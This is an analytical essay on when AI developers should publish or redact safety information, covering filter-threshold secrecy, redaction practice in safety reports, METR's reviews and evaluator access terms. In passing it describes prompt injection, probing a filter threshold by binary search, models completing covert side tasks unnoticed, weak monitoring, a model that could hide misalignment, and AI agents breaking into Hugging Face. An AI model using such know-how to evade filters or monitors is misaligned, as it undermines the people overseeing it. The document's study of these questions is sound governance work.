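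Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) answered in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these arguments depend on facts about software. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Where these conditions fail, publication may mainly help attackers. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key locks.

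Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because AI can exploit social habits that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls and deal with false alarms.

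Their argument about patching concerned society's weaknesses more than flaws inside AI models, but some model flaws are also hard to fix. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions. Developers may therefore never be able to fully prevent prompt injection, although they can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. Publishing a new prompt injection still warns people to limit what their AI systems can do, but it may not lead to a complete fix.

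The case against obscurity is strongest for information that helps defenders make improvements, such as a filter's general design, the method used to test it, or its failure rate. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is strongest for a working attack that exploits a flaw no one can fix. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in "a significant fraction of cases". They deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a publication that fails their test might still be worthwhile.

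### Five questions to ask in order

Both sides of this debate rely on the same few facts, which a reviewer can check one at a time. An early check sometimes makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. What is already public, or easy to work out? Withholding a fact that attackers have or will soon find protects nobody. AI is making this more common for software flaws. In November 2026 both Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter periods of secrecy for flaws, partly because several parties are now more likely to find the same one. Hints have also become more dangerous. Willison (2026) relays an account from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, whose website received attempted attacks about ten minutes after developers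 had shared a security fix for discussion. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes that a rumour of a flaw can be enough for an AI agent to find it. This gives developers a stronger reason to use the vaguer redaction notices that California's law allows. The reviewer should disregard the argument that somebody else will publish soon, because everyone in the field could use it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

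2. Who could use the rest? Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A state intelligence agency may need no help, and a casual troublemaker may not understand a research paper. Finished code widens the group of people who can use a finding, while a general description narrows it. The reviewer should ask the same question about defenders, since a large company may already know what a small one would learn from the publication.

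3. How quickly could defenders respond? The relevant period ends when a fix protects most users, which may be long after an engineer writes it. A developer can update a filter on its own servers for everyone at once, but software on millions of separate machines takes longer. Silvanovich warns that attackers can now work out a flaw almost immediately from its fix, so people who haven't installed the fix are exposed as soon as it comes out.

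4. Could anyone undo the release? A company can change a password or a filter setting after a leak, but it cannot recall the forty conversations or downloaded model weights. When release is irreversible and the earlier answers are uncertain, the company has good reason to wait.

5. Would a smaller audience do? Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tiered disclosure, with detailed scenarios and parameters reserved for trusted technical bodies. They suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact values, which may also be more sensitive. The smaller audience needs the skill and authority to act, or the company gives up outside scrutiny and gets little in return.

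Filter thresholds, the scores at which a filter blocks something, are a common example of information to share with only a small audience. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing a system's design and evaluation methods but sharing thresholds only through trusted channels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes thresholds only in the fullest of its three levels of disclosure to evaluators, and warns that a leak at that level could help attackers.

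### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the invented company's poison filter scores every draft answer from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score 0.80 or more. If the company published the threshold, researchers could test whether 0.80 was too lenient, but attackers could also practise on a similar filter of their own, without risking their accounts, until their requests produced answers that scored 0.79.

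All the numbers here are invented. The unit is one dangerous answer reaching a person who means harm, counted over a year and compared with telling nobody the threshold. The assumptions are:

- The threshold is too lenient, and each month 10 dangerous answers reach people who made no special effort to evade the filter. Correcting it would stop these answers.
- The public has a 60% chance of spotting the problem and getting the company to correct it. The regulator has a 40% chance. Either way, the correction takes two months from the day they receive the threshold.
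- Attackers who know the threshold obtain 10 extra dangerous answers a month. Whoever received the original threshold also receives the corrected one, so the correction does not stop these attackers.
- Secrecy would protect the threshold for six months. After that, attackers would have worked it out themselves, or the company would have added a second safeguard that made it useless to them.
- There is a 5% chance that the threshold leaks from the regulator immediately.

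If the company publishes at once, a correction would have ten months of the year to take effect. The expected benefit is 60% of 100 answers, or 60 answers prevented. The expected harm is 10 extra answers a month for six months, also 60, so publishing would be no better than staying silent.

If only the regulator receives the threshold, the expected benefit is 40% of 100, or 40. The harm is 5% of 60, or 3.

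If the company publishes after 90 days, the correction has only seven months to take effect, so the benefit falls to 60% of 70, or 42. The harm falls to 30, because secrecy would have protected the threshold for only three more months.

| Option | Benefit | Harm | Net, if secrecy would last 6 months | Net, if 1 month | Net, if 3 months | Net, if 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 60 | 60 | 0 | +50 | +30 | −60 |
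| Regulator only | 40 | 3 | +37 | +39.5 | +38.5 | +34 |
| Publish after 90 days | 42 | 30 | +12 | +42 | +42 | −48 |

The benefit and harm columns are also based on six months of secrecy. If the other assumptions stay the same, immediate publication is best when secrecy would last less than about eight weeks, a 90-day delay is best when it would last between eight weeks and about three and a half months, and telling only the regulator is best when it would last longer.

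The risk of a leak matters much less. With six months of secrecy, the chance of a leak would have to reach about 47% before delayed publication became the better choice. The regulator's competence matters more, because delayed publication is also better if the regulator has less than a 15% chance of getting the threshold corrected. An agency with no staff to test filters could easily be that ineffective.

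A company that wants to keep a threshold secret should therefore have to estimate how long the secret would last. It could time outside testers as they try to find the threshold. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) can help interpret the result. One factor in its model is how much an attacker learns from each attempt, as *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains. An attacker with a copy of the scoring model could find a threshold set to two decimal places in about seven well-chosen attempts, by halving the range of possible values with each message. If the company blocked accounts after two suspicious messages, the search would take longer and secrecy would be worth more.

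The calculation treats every dangerous answer as equally bad, which would be a serious mistake for a filter against biological weapons, where one answer could outweigh all the others. It also leaves out the value of accountability. If the company had chosen 0.80 because a stricter threshold annoyed paying customers, the public would have a reason to know that even if the disclosure prevented no poisonings.

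## Redacting a company's safety report and checking the redactions

A developer that keeps its filter threshold secret usually still has to publish something about the filter, so someone removes passages from a finished report and makes sure the rest still makes sense. Anthropic's redactions are the best documented, because since 2025 the company has let METR read several of its reports in full and comment publicly, in some cases on the redactions themselves.

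### What companies promise to publish

Anthropic redacted its Opus 4.6 report because of misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, and weighed commercial sensitivity against the public benefit of disclosure. It had taken nearly the same approach in its first report of this kind, a pilot on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) let its internal Stress-Testing Team, and technical employees more broadly, read the full pilot report, and asked the team to comment on the redactions.

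Other developers' frameworks, in their 2025 versions, were looser:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 committed the company to publish, for major releases, the scope of its testing, its results in each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI could redact or summarise where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 was mainly concerned with telling governments. If a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aimed to share relevant information with the authorities, subject to confidentiality and to concerns about proprietary information.
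- xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 listed information that the company "may" publish. xAI reserved the right to redact for public safety, national security and intellectual property, and held out the possibility of unredacted versions for qualified outside testers and government agencies.

A company that doesn't publish something has broken its word if it wrote that it "will" publish it, but not if it wrote "may". OpenAI also gave its grounds for redaction only as examples, so it could add others. Of these four developers, only Anthropic committed to weighing commercial secrecy against the public benefit of a passage.

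Companies often revise these policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the company's framework since its previous Risk Report. Anyone judging a redaction should therefore check it first against the version in force when the company made the redaction, and then against California's law, which has applied to the large developers since January 2026 regardless of their own policies.

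### Sorting the passages by audience

The first step is to decide who should get each passage. This is hardest for models that a company uses internally, because outsiders often cannot test them and know only what the company says. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for developers to answer about models whose work shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data.

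They organise their list by topic: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They also recommend audiences for many of the answers, roughly as follows.

| Fact about an internally used model | For the public | For regulators or outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| How it relates to released models | After a short delay | First |
| Benchmark scores | At each major update, or every 90 days if sooner | The same |
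| Share of computing power it uses | A normalised or general figure | Exact amounts, where a summary is impossible or could fuel a race |
| What staff use it for | General kinds of task, such as coding | The specific pipelines, and how autonomously it works in them |
| How the company keeps it safe | Training methods; a general account of safeguards | Details of monitoring systems and classifiers |
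| How the company governs its use | Escalation procedures; policies for raising concerns | Which employees have access; details of audits |

In most rows, the public learns in general terms what the company does, and a smaller audience learns the details that a competitor or attacker could use. The distinction between training methods and safeguards is especially useful because disclosing that a company trained its model on a written set of principles rarely shows anyone how to defeat it, but describing the monitoring system might.

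Charnock and colleagues don't regard this division as settled. They leave the choice between public and private disclosure to developers for now, and call for further work on it. They do name four disclosures that they think offer significant benefit at little cost to the company:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it plans to respond;
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones;
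- which safeguards it applies to them;
- what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

The proportion in the last item is a good example of a fact that should be public. Publishing this single percentage would reveal nothing about how the pipeline works, but if it fell from 90% to 20%, outsiders would learn a lot about how far the company relies on AI to check AI.

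Their argument about embarrassment is less convincing. They suggest that where a company's internal governance is inadequate, third parties could agree to keep their reviews confidential, which would make the company more willing to open its files. They also worry that a duty to publish would discourage companies from examining themselves closely. Both effects are plausible, but under this arrangement the public would be least likely to hear about the companies with the worst governance. Embarrassment is also not a ground for redaction in the American state laws or in Anthropic's policy.

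### Labelling, summarising and keeping the cuts

After sorting the passages, the editor should label each cut where the text is missing. In the invented company's report on its poison filters, "[Two sentences removed for public safety. They quote the wording that defeated the filter.]" would be far more informative than "[Redacted]". Readers would know how much text is missing, what kind of information it contained and why the company removed it, and could object if the reason seemed wrong.

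By contrast, the contents list in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report doesn't give the subject of the redacted appendix. Readers of the list can only guess it from the neighbouring entries, which cover protection levels and the security of model weights.

If a passage has two reasons for secrecy, the editor should try to split it and label each part separately. Suppose one paragraph describes both a filter's design, which a competitor might copy, and the phrases that get past it. The company may be willing to publish the design in a year, after competitors have caught up, but never the phrases. If the whole paragraph had a single label, the design would have to stay secret as long as the phrases did.

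The next step is to summarise what the missing text contributed to the argument. In its November assessment of research at Anthropic, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what the company had asked it to remove. In such cases, the summary can at least identify which conclusion relies on the missing text. For example, it might say, "We removed the main evidence for the claim that the filter works in languages other than English." This gives an attacker a much smaller hint than the evidence itself would, and readers know not to take the claim as demonstrated.

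Finally, the company keeps the full text, which California requires it to do for five years. It would be sensible to record who approved each cut and what harm they thought publication would cause. Otherwise, an investigator who reads the passage four years later will have to work out why it was cut, when the competitors or attackers who worried the company may no longer be a threat.

### METR's four criteria

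All these steps leave the company judging its own cuts. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR the full report alongside the redacted one and asked for public comments on the planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four criteria, which METR describes as part of the request it received:

1. **Scope**: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
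2. **Justification**: does the reviewer agree with the reasons that the company gave in public?
3. **Balance**: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality**: do any of the redactions bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

A redaction can pass some of these tests and fail others. A company might truthfully label a paragraph as commercially sensitive, but redacting it could still fail the balancing test if the paragraph contains the only evidence that a safeguard works. The American redaction clauses require secrecy to be necessary to protect a listed interest, which is close to the second test, but they do not include the third.

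The redactions in the pilot were limited in scope. Anthropic had cut details of its training methods and data filtering, of the differences between generations of its models, and of its progress on internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, and thought this confirmation was valuable because it gave the public some assurance that the company hadn't altered other parts of the text. METR accepted both of Anthropic's reasons for the cuts, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and judged that publishing any of the passages would have helped transparency or safety only marginally, or even done harm.

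The materiality check produced the most useful result. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to be dangerous, and that the same assessment covered the later Opus 4.1. It based this partly on redacted information about how much the two models differed in capability from each other and from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR relied on that information, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final public version added some details about the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It also disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

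METR considered it appropriate to keep the estimate itself secret, but it also identified these redactions as the only ones material to its assessment. A redaction can therefore be both important and justified, and the remedy is to tell readers what kind of evidence exists and who has seen it. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, but they know which part of the argument depends on it.

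METR has since used materiality statements for other companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no additional redacted information from any of them was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement lets readers stop worrying about most of the redactions, but it is only as reliable as the evaluator's judgement of what was important, and a reader interested in a different question might have found other passages important.

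### Five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies the same criteria to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR worked from a version that Anthropic shared on March 3, 2026. The public version contained five redactions, each with a footnote giving a reason.

| Redactions | Anthropic's label | METR's verdict on the label |
|---|---|---|
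| Three | Intellectual property | Appropriate |
| One | Intellectual property | Contains no intellectual property, but is commercially sensitive |
| One | Public safety | "Public safety and operational security" would be more appropriate |

METR had little concern about the fourth passage and described the intellectual-property labels as appropriate overall. A regulator might be stricter, because California's redaction clause protects trade secrets, and commercially sensitive information isn't always a trade secret. For example, an unflattering comparison with a competitor's product could reduce a company's sales even if the competitor could easily make the same comparison. If California's law required the company to publish the document, a loosely applied label could hide a redaction that the law doesn't allow.

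The correction to the fifth label also matters in practice. "Public safety" suggests information that could help somebody hurt people, such as a recipe for a poison, which may stay dangerous indefinitely. "Operational security" suggests details of the company's defences, which lose much of their value to an attacker once the company replaces them. A reader who knows that both reasons apply can ask the company to review the passage after upgrading its defences.

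On balance, METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The exception was some information in one passage, which Anthropic could have released with little harm. METR also reported that the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions. This was a good result for Anthropic, though it would have been better if the company had released the harmless part of that one passage.

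The review also exposed a limit of this kind of check. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and some of the answers contained facts that appeared nowhere in the report, redacted or not:

- Anthropic had used an automated scan to estimate whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. The scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic human review found nothing more worrying in the unscanned tasks, and METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.
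- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.
- Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR had wanted to know why. Anthropic explained, and METR withdrew its objection without publishing the explanation.

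METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts in the report. A company could therefore meet all four criteria by leaving an awkward fact out of the draft, because there would be no redaction to examine. Nothing indicates that Anthropic left these facts out for that reason, and the second would have made its model look less dangerous. Still, a useful addition to the four criteria would be to ask whether the reviewer learned anything outside the report that changed its opinion and, if so, why the report omits it.

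Sometimes the company doesn't know about the missing fact either. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report omitted the platforms on which contractors were using its models without bioweapon filters, because the company had not considered them a source of risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. A carefully redacted report can also make a weak argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report's section on the risk of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion.

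### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In a more troubling case, a passage in the public version of the August 2026 Risk Report was probably accurate but gave readers the wrong impression. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The number 2 matters because it appears in Anthropic's own policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. The threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than something else such as more computing power. Readers could therefore learn from the public sentence that Anthropic was still below the threshold, but not how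 far below.

METR had the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

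The figure of 1.97 comes from one indicator, so it is not a measurement of the overall acceleration. It is also less than 2, which means that Anthropic could defend its public sentence as literally true. But a reader of that sentence could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. The private version described a company that might already have crossed its own threshold, and METR thought it plausible that it had. (Anthropic announced in November, in an amended securities filing, that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models.)

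Under the four criteria, the missing information was highly material because it affected whether the threshold had been crossed, and the justification for withholding it is hard to see. The indicators behind the estimate might help a competitor, but the words "close to 2, and possibly above it" would hardly help one. Anthropic could have kept every figure secret and still published its uncertainty.

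An editor can guard against this by rereading the public version and checking whether someone who knew the full text would find any of its conclusions misleading. A misleading conclusion needs rewriting even if every word of it is true. This check is hard for the person who made the cuts, because they remember what the missing passages said. A colleague who has read only the public version could write down what they think each conclusion means, and the editor could compare those answers with the full text.

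METR found a second material gap in the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the section on models pursuing harmful aims of their own and is based only on Anthropic's internal version. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the finding became public.

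Their finding is more informative than an ordinary materiality statement because it shows whether the redacted evidence supported or undermined the company's case. A reader who learns only that the evidence was important cannot tell whether to be more or less worried. In the 2025 pilot, the material redactions supported Anthropic's case, so making them weakened the company's public argument. In August, the missing examples counted against the company. Reviewers should say whether the missing text helps or hurts the company whenever they can do so without revealing it, and should be more demanding about balance when a cut makes the company look safer.

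These reviews also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. In the same commentary, thezvi welcomes how much the report reveals, on the assumption that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it". METR could test that assumption only against what Anthropic chose to show it.

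### Asking a Claude model to check the redactions

For the August report, Anthropic also tried a reviewer with much wider access to its files, an instance of its Claude Mythos 5 model. The model had access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the codebase, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes.

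The model's review began by acknowledging a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's claims about Claude models. It described the section as candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms, which Anthropic published:

- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data, on which the section relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into that data.
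- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that the model rated among the most informative about alignment. The review argued that the company could have published an abstracted version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the stated level of risk. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. It did not restore the incident in any form.

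Using a model to find bad redactions has several advantages. The model could search for facts that never entered the draft, which METR's four criteria do not cover. It could also read material that a company might hesitate to show outsiders, and a 24-minute review is cheap enough to repeat with every draft. The third criticism is also specific enough to act on, because it names one cut and a less drastic alternative.

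The review is much weaker as evidence for the public. Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions, controlled its access and decided whether to publish the result. The section argued that Claude models are unlikely to be dangerously misaligned, and a model hiding its misalignment would have had a strong incentive to approve it. The review is therefore least reliable in the situation that the report was supposed to rule out. Readers also cannot check the claim about the incident, because the incident is still secret.

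The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise. A company-controlled reviewer might call a report candid whether or not it was, but it has less apparent reason to falsely call a redaction excessive. Anthropic also agreed that the complaint was fair. Still, a language model can misjudge the importance of an incident or miss a good reason for secrecy that wasn't recorded in the files it searched.

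The review would be most useful as a list of leads for a human evaluator. METR, for instance, could read the account of the incident, decide whether an abstracted version would endanger anyone, and publish its verdict under the four criteria. Anthropic could strengthen the check by letting the evaluator write the model's instructions and run the model several times, and by agreeing in advance to publish the criticisms. For each redaction the model flags, Anthropic would then need to revise the passage or explain publicly why it is leaving it unchanged.

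## Agreeing what an outside evaluator may see and publish

An outside evaluator such as METR can check a developer's redactions only if the developer shows it the full text. Usually, the evaluator sees material that the public cannot and then publishes its conclusions, which gives the public an opinion from someone other than the company. An outside opinion is useful because AI companies themselves have supplied most of the details about their technology and its risks, as Chan and Huamani noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a report for the Associated Press.

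The value of an outside evaluator's opinion depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see and publish. The two sides should agree on these terms before the evaluator reads anything, because an evaluator that has already found something alarming is in a poor position to negotiate for the right to publish it.

### Five terms to settle

- **Access**: which documents, models and employees the evaluator can reach, and whether the developer may refuse individual requests. An evaluator that reads only a finished report can test its argument but will struggle to find out what the company left out.
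- **Staff security**: which of the evaluator's employees may see the material, on whose computers, and what both sides must do after a leak.
- **Redaction**: who may remove text from the evaluator's report, and on what grounds. A right to remove any non-public information covers nearly everything the evaluator came to see.
- **Veto**: whether the developer may stop publication altogether.
- **Statements about redactions**: whether the evaluator may tell readers that text is missing and that its conclusions depend on it.

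A developer may not need a veto over an evaluator's report if it can withdraw from the evaluation unnoticed. In METR's spring 2026 pilot, the four participating companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR let each participant withdraw silently any time before that participant approved the release of its non-public information. A company that disliked the direction of the assessment could have left, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

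### The terms Anthropic announced in October 2026

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but only in categories set beforehand, and METR may describe the redactions to its readers.

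Fixing the categories in advance stops a developer from adding a new reason for secrecy after reading an embarrassing draft. This helps less if the categories are broad. Anthropic, for example, regards compute and training information as commercially sensitive. If the agreed categories include all such information, an evaluator studying how fast the company's training is improving could lose most of its evidence even if Anthropic keeps to the agreement.

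A narrower category would solve part of this problem. For example, the contract could let Anthropic remove the amount of computing power it used for a training run, but let METR publish how many times larger that amount was than the previous year's. A competitor would learn much less from the ratio than from the amount, and readers often need the ratio to judge a claim about acceleration.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Tests are hard to repeat under this kind of agreement, because other researchers cannot redo an analysis of data that only METR may see.

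### How METR studied acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research and development at Anthropic, published on November 5, most clearly shows what a developer can share with an evaluator and still keep from the public. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell model use. METR used most of them for data analysis.

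Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR still got more access than it expected. This included benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR neither requested nor received permission to try those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements.

The redaction terms were much looser than the ones Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The assessment began two months before the October announcement, though its last two weeks overlapped with the new access.

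METR published its review of the August Risk Report's misalignment section on October 20, but it had also taken on the work before the new arrangement was announced. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that they did not have the access described in the announcement and that they expected future engagements to have different terms.

| Arrangement | What METR could see | What the company could redact | Whether the company could stop publication |
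|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, spring 2026 | Their most capable internal models; non-public information | Any non-public information about itself | No, but it could withdraw silently |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Any part of the review | Yes |
| Acceleration assessment, November 5 | Internal data; about fifteen interviews | Any non-public information | METR controlled its conclusions |
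| Terms announced October 15 | Employee-like access for six staff | Only categories set beforehand | No |

The heavy redactions in November are therefore poor evidence of how the October terms will work. But they do show what Anthropic chose to protect when it was free to decide, and a negotiator could test a proposed list of categories by checking which of the November redactions the list would still allow.

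### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives the main results:

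- Scores have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Under other reasonable choices of method, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

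The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the benchmark evidence could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

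METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress had gone from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight. That was sensible, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait days for a training run.

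The redactions make it hard for anyone else to narrow these ranges. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that the table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are. METR's criteria for reviewing redactions include a materiality statement for this purpose.

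One gap concerns bottlenecks, the parts of the research process that could hold back progress even as AI speeds up the rest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis. This is a serious loss because a government deciding whether to intervene would most want to know whether progress will keep accelerating, and the redacted analysis bears on that question more than benchmark scores from the past year do.

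Mowshowitz also infers that METR's private case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, since METR saw training metrics, internal forecasts of a future model's performance and Anthropic's own analyses of its acceleration. But readers cannot test the inference. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

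### Whether the evidence should be public

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that outside evaluators should produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible, because she thinks safety standards cannot rest on private judgement. Readers would have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

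She expects three benefits. Developers would learn from each other how to train and monitor models safely, which they struggle to do in private because sharing details with competitors is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than employees from going faster, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

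She accepts that redactions for intellectual property will prevent complete openness, but she thinks METR came close in its investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its code or prompts. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she can.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI could redact non-public information in that investigation. Anthropic had the same broad right in November. METR worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs. It reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The two assessments gave readers very different amounts of evidence despite similar redaction rights. The subject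 matter probably explains much of the difference, because transcripts of a break-in reveal less about how to build a better model than training metrics do.

Anthropic's case for withholding is strongest for that second kind of evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If a technique had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, publishing the proof could help every competitor do the same. This argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, but people who want AI development to slow down should still take it seriously.

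Cotra and McCandlish both base their arguments on the fact that competitors read what a developer publishes. Cotra wants developers to copy each other's safety practices, while McCandlish wants to stop them from copying what makes research faster. Both aims can be met when a developer can publish safety information without revealing how to speed up research. For example, a description of how often a monitoring system misses misbehaviour would help other developers improve their own monitoring but give them little help in training a stronger model. Cotra's case for publishing such evidence should usually prevail unless publication would help an attacker.

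Publishing all the evidence about acceleration seems too much to ask, but the public need not depend on a single evaluator's reading of it. Anthropic could let a second team study the same redacted material without first seeing METR's conclusions, and both teams could publish their estimates. If one team arrived at 2 and the other at 1.2, readers would learn how much of METR's figure depended on judgement. This would provide some of the scrutiny of evaluators that Cotra wants, though it would not give the field the shared evidence she thinks standards require.

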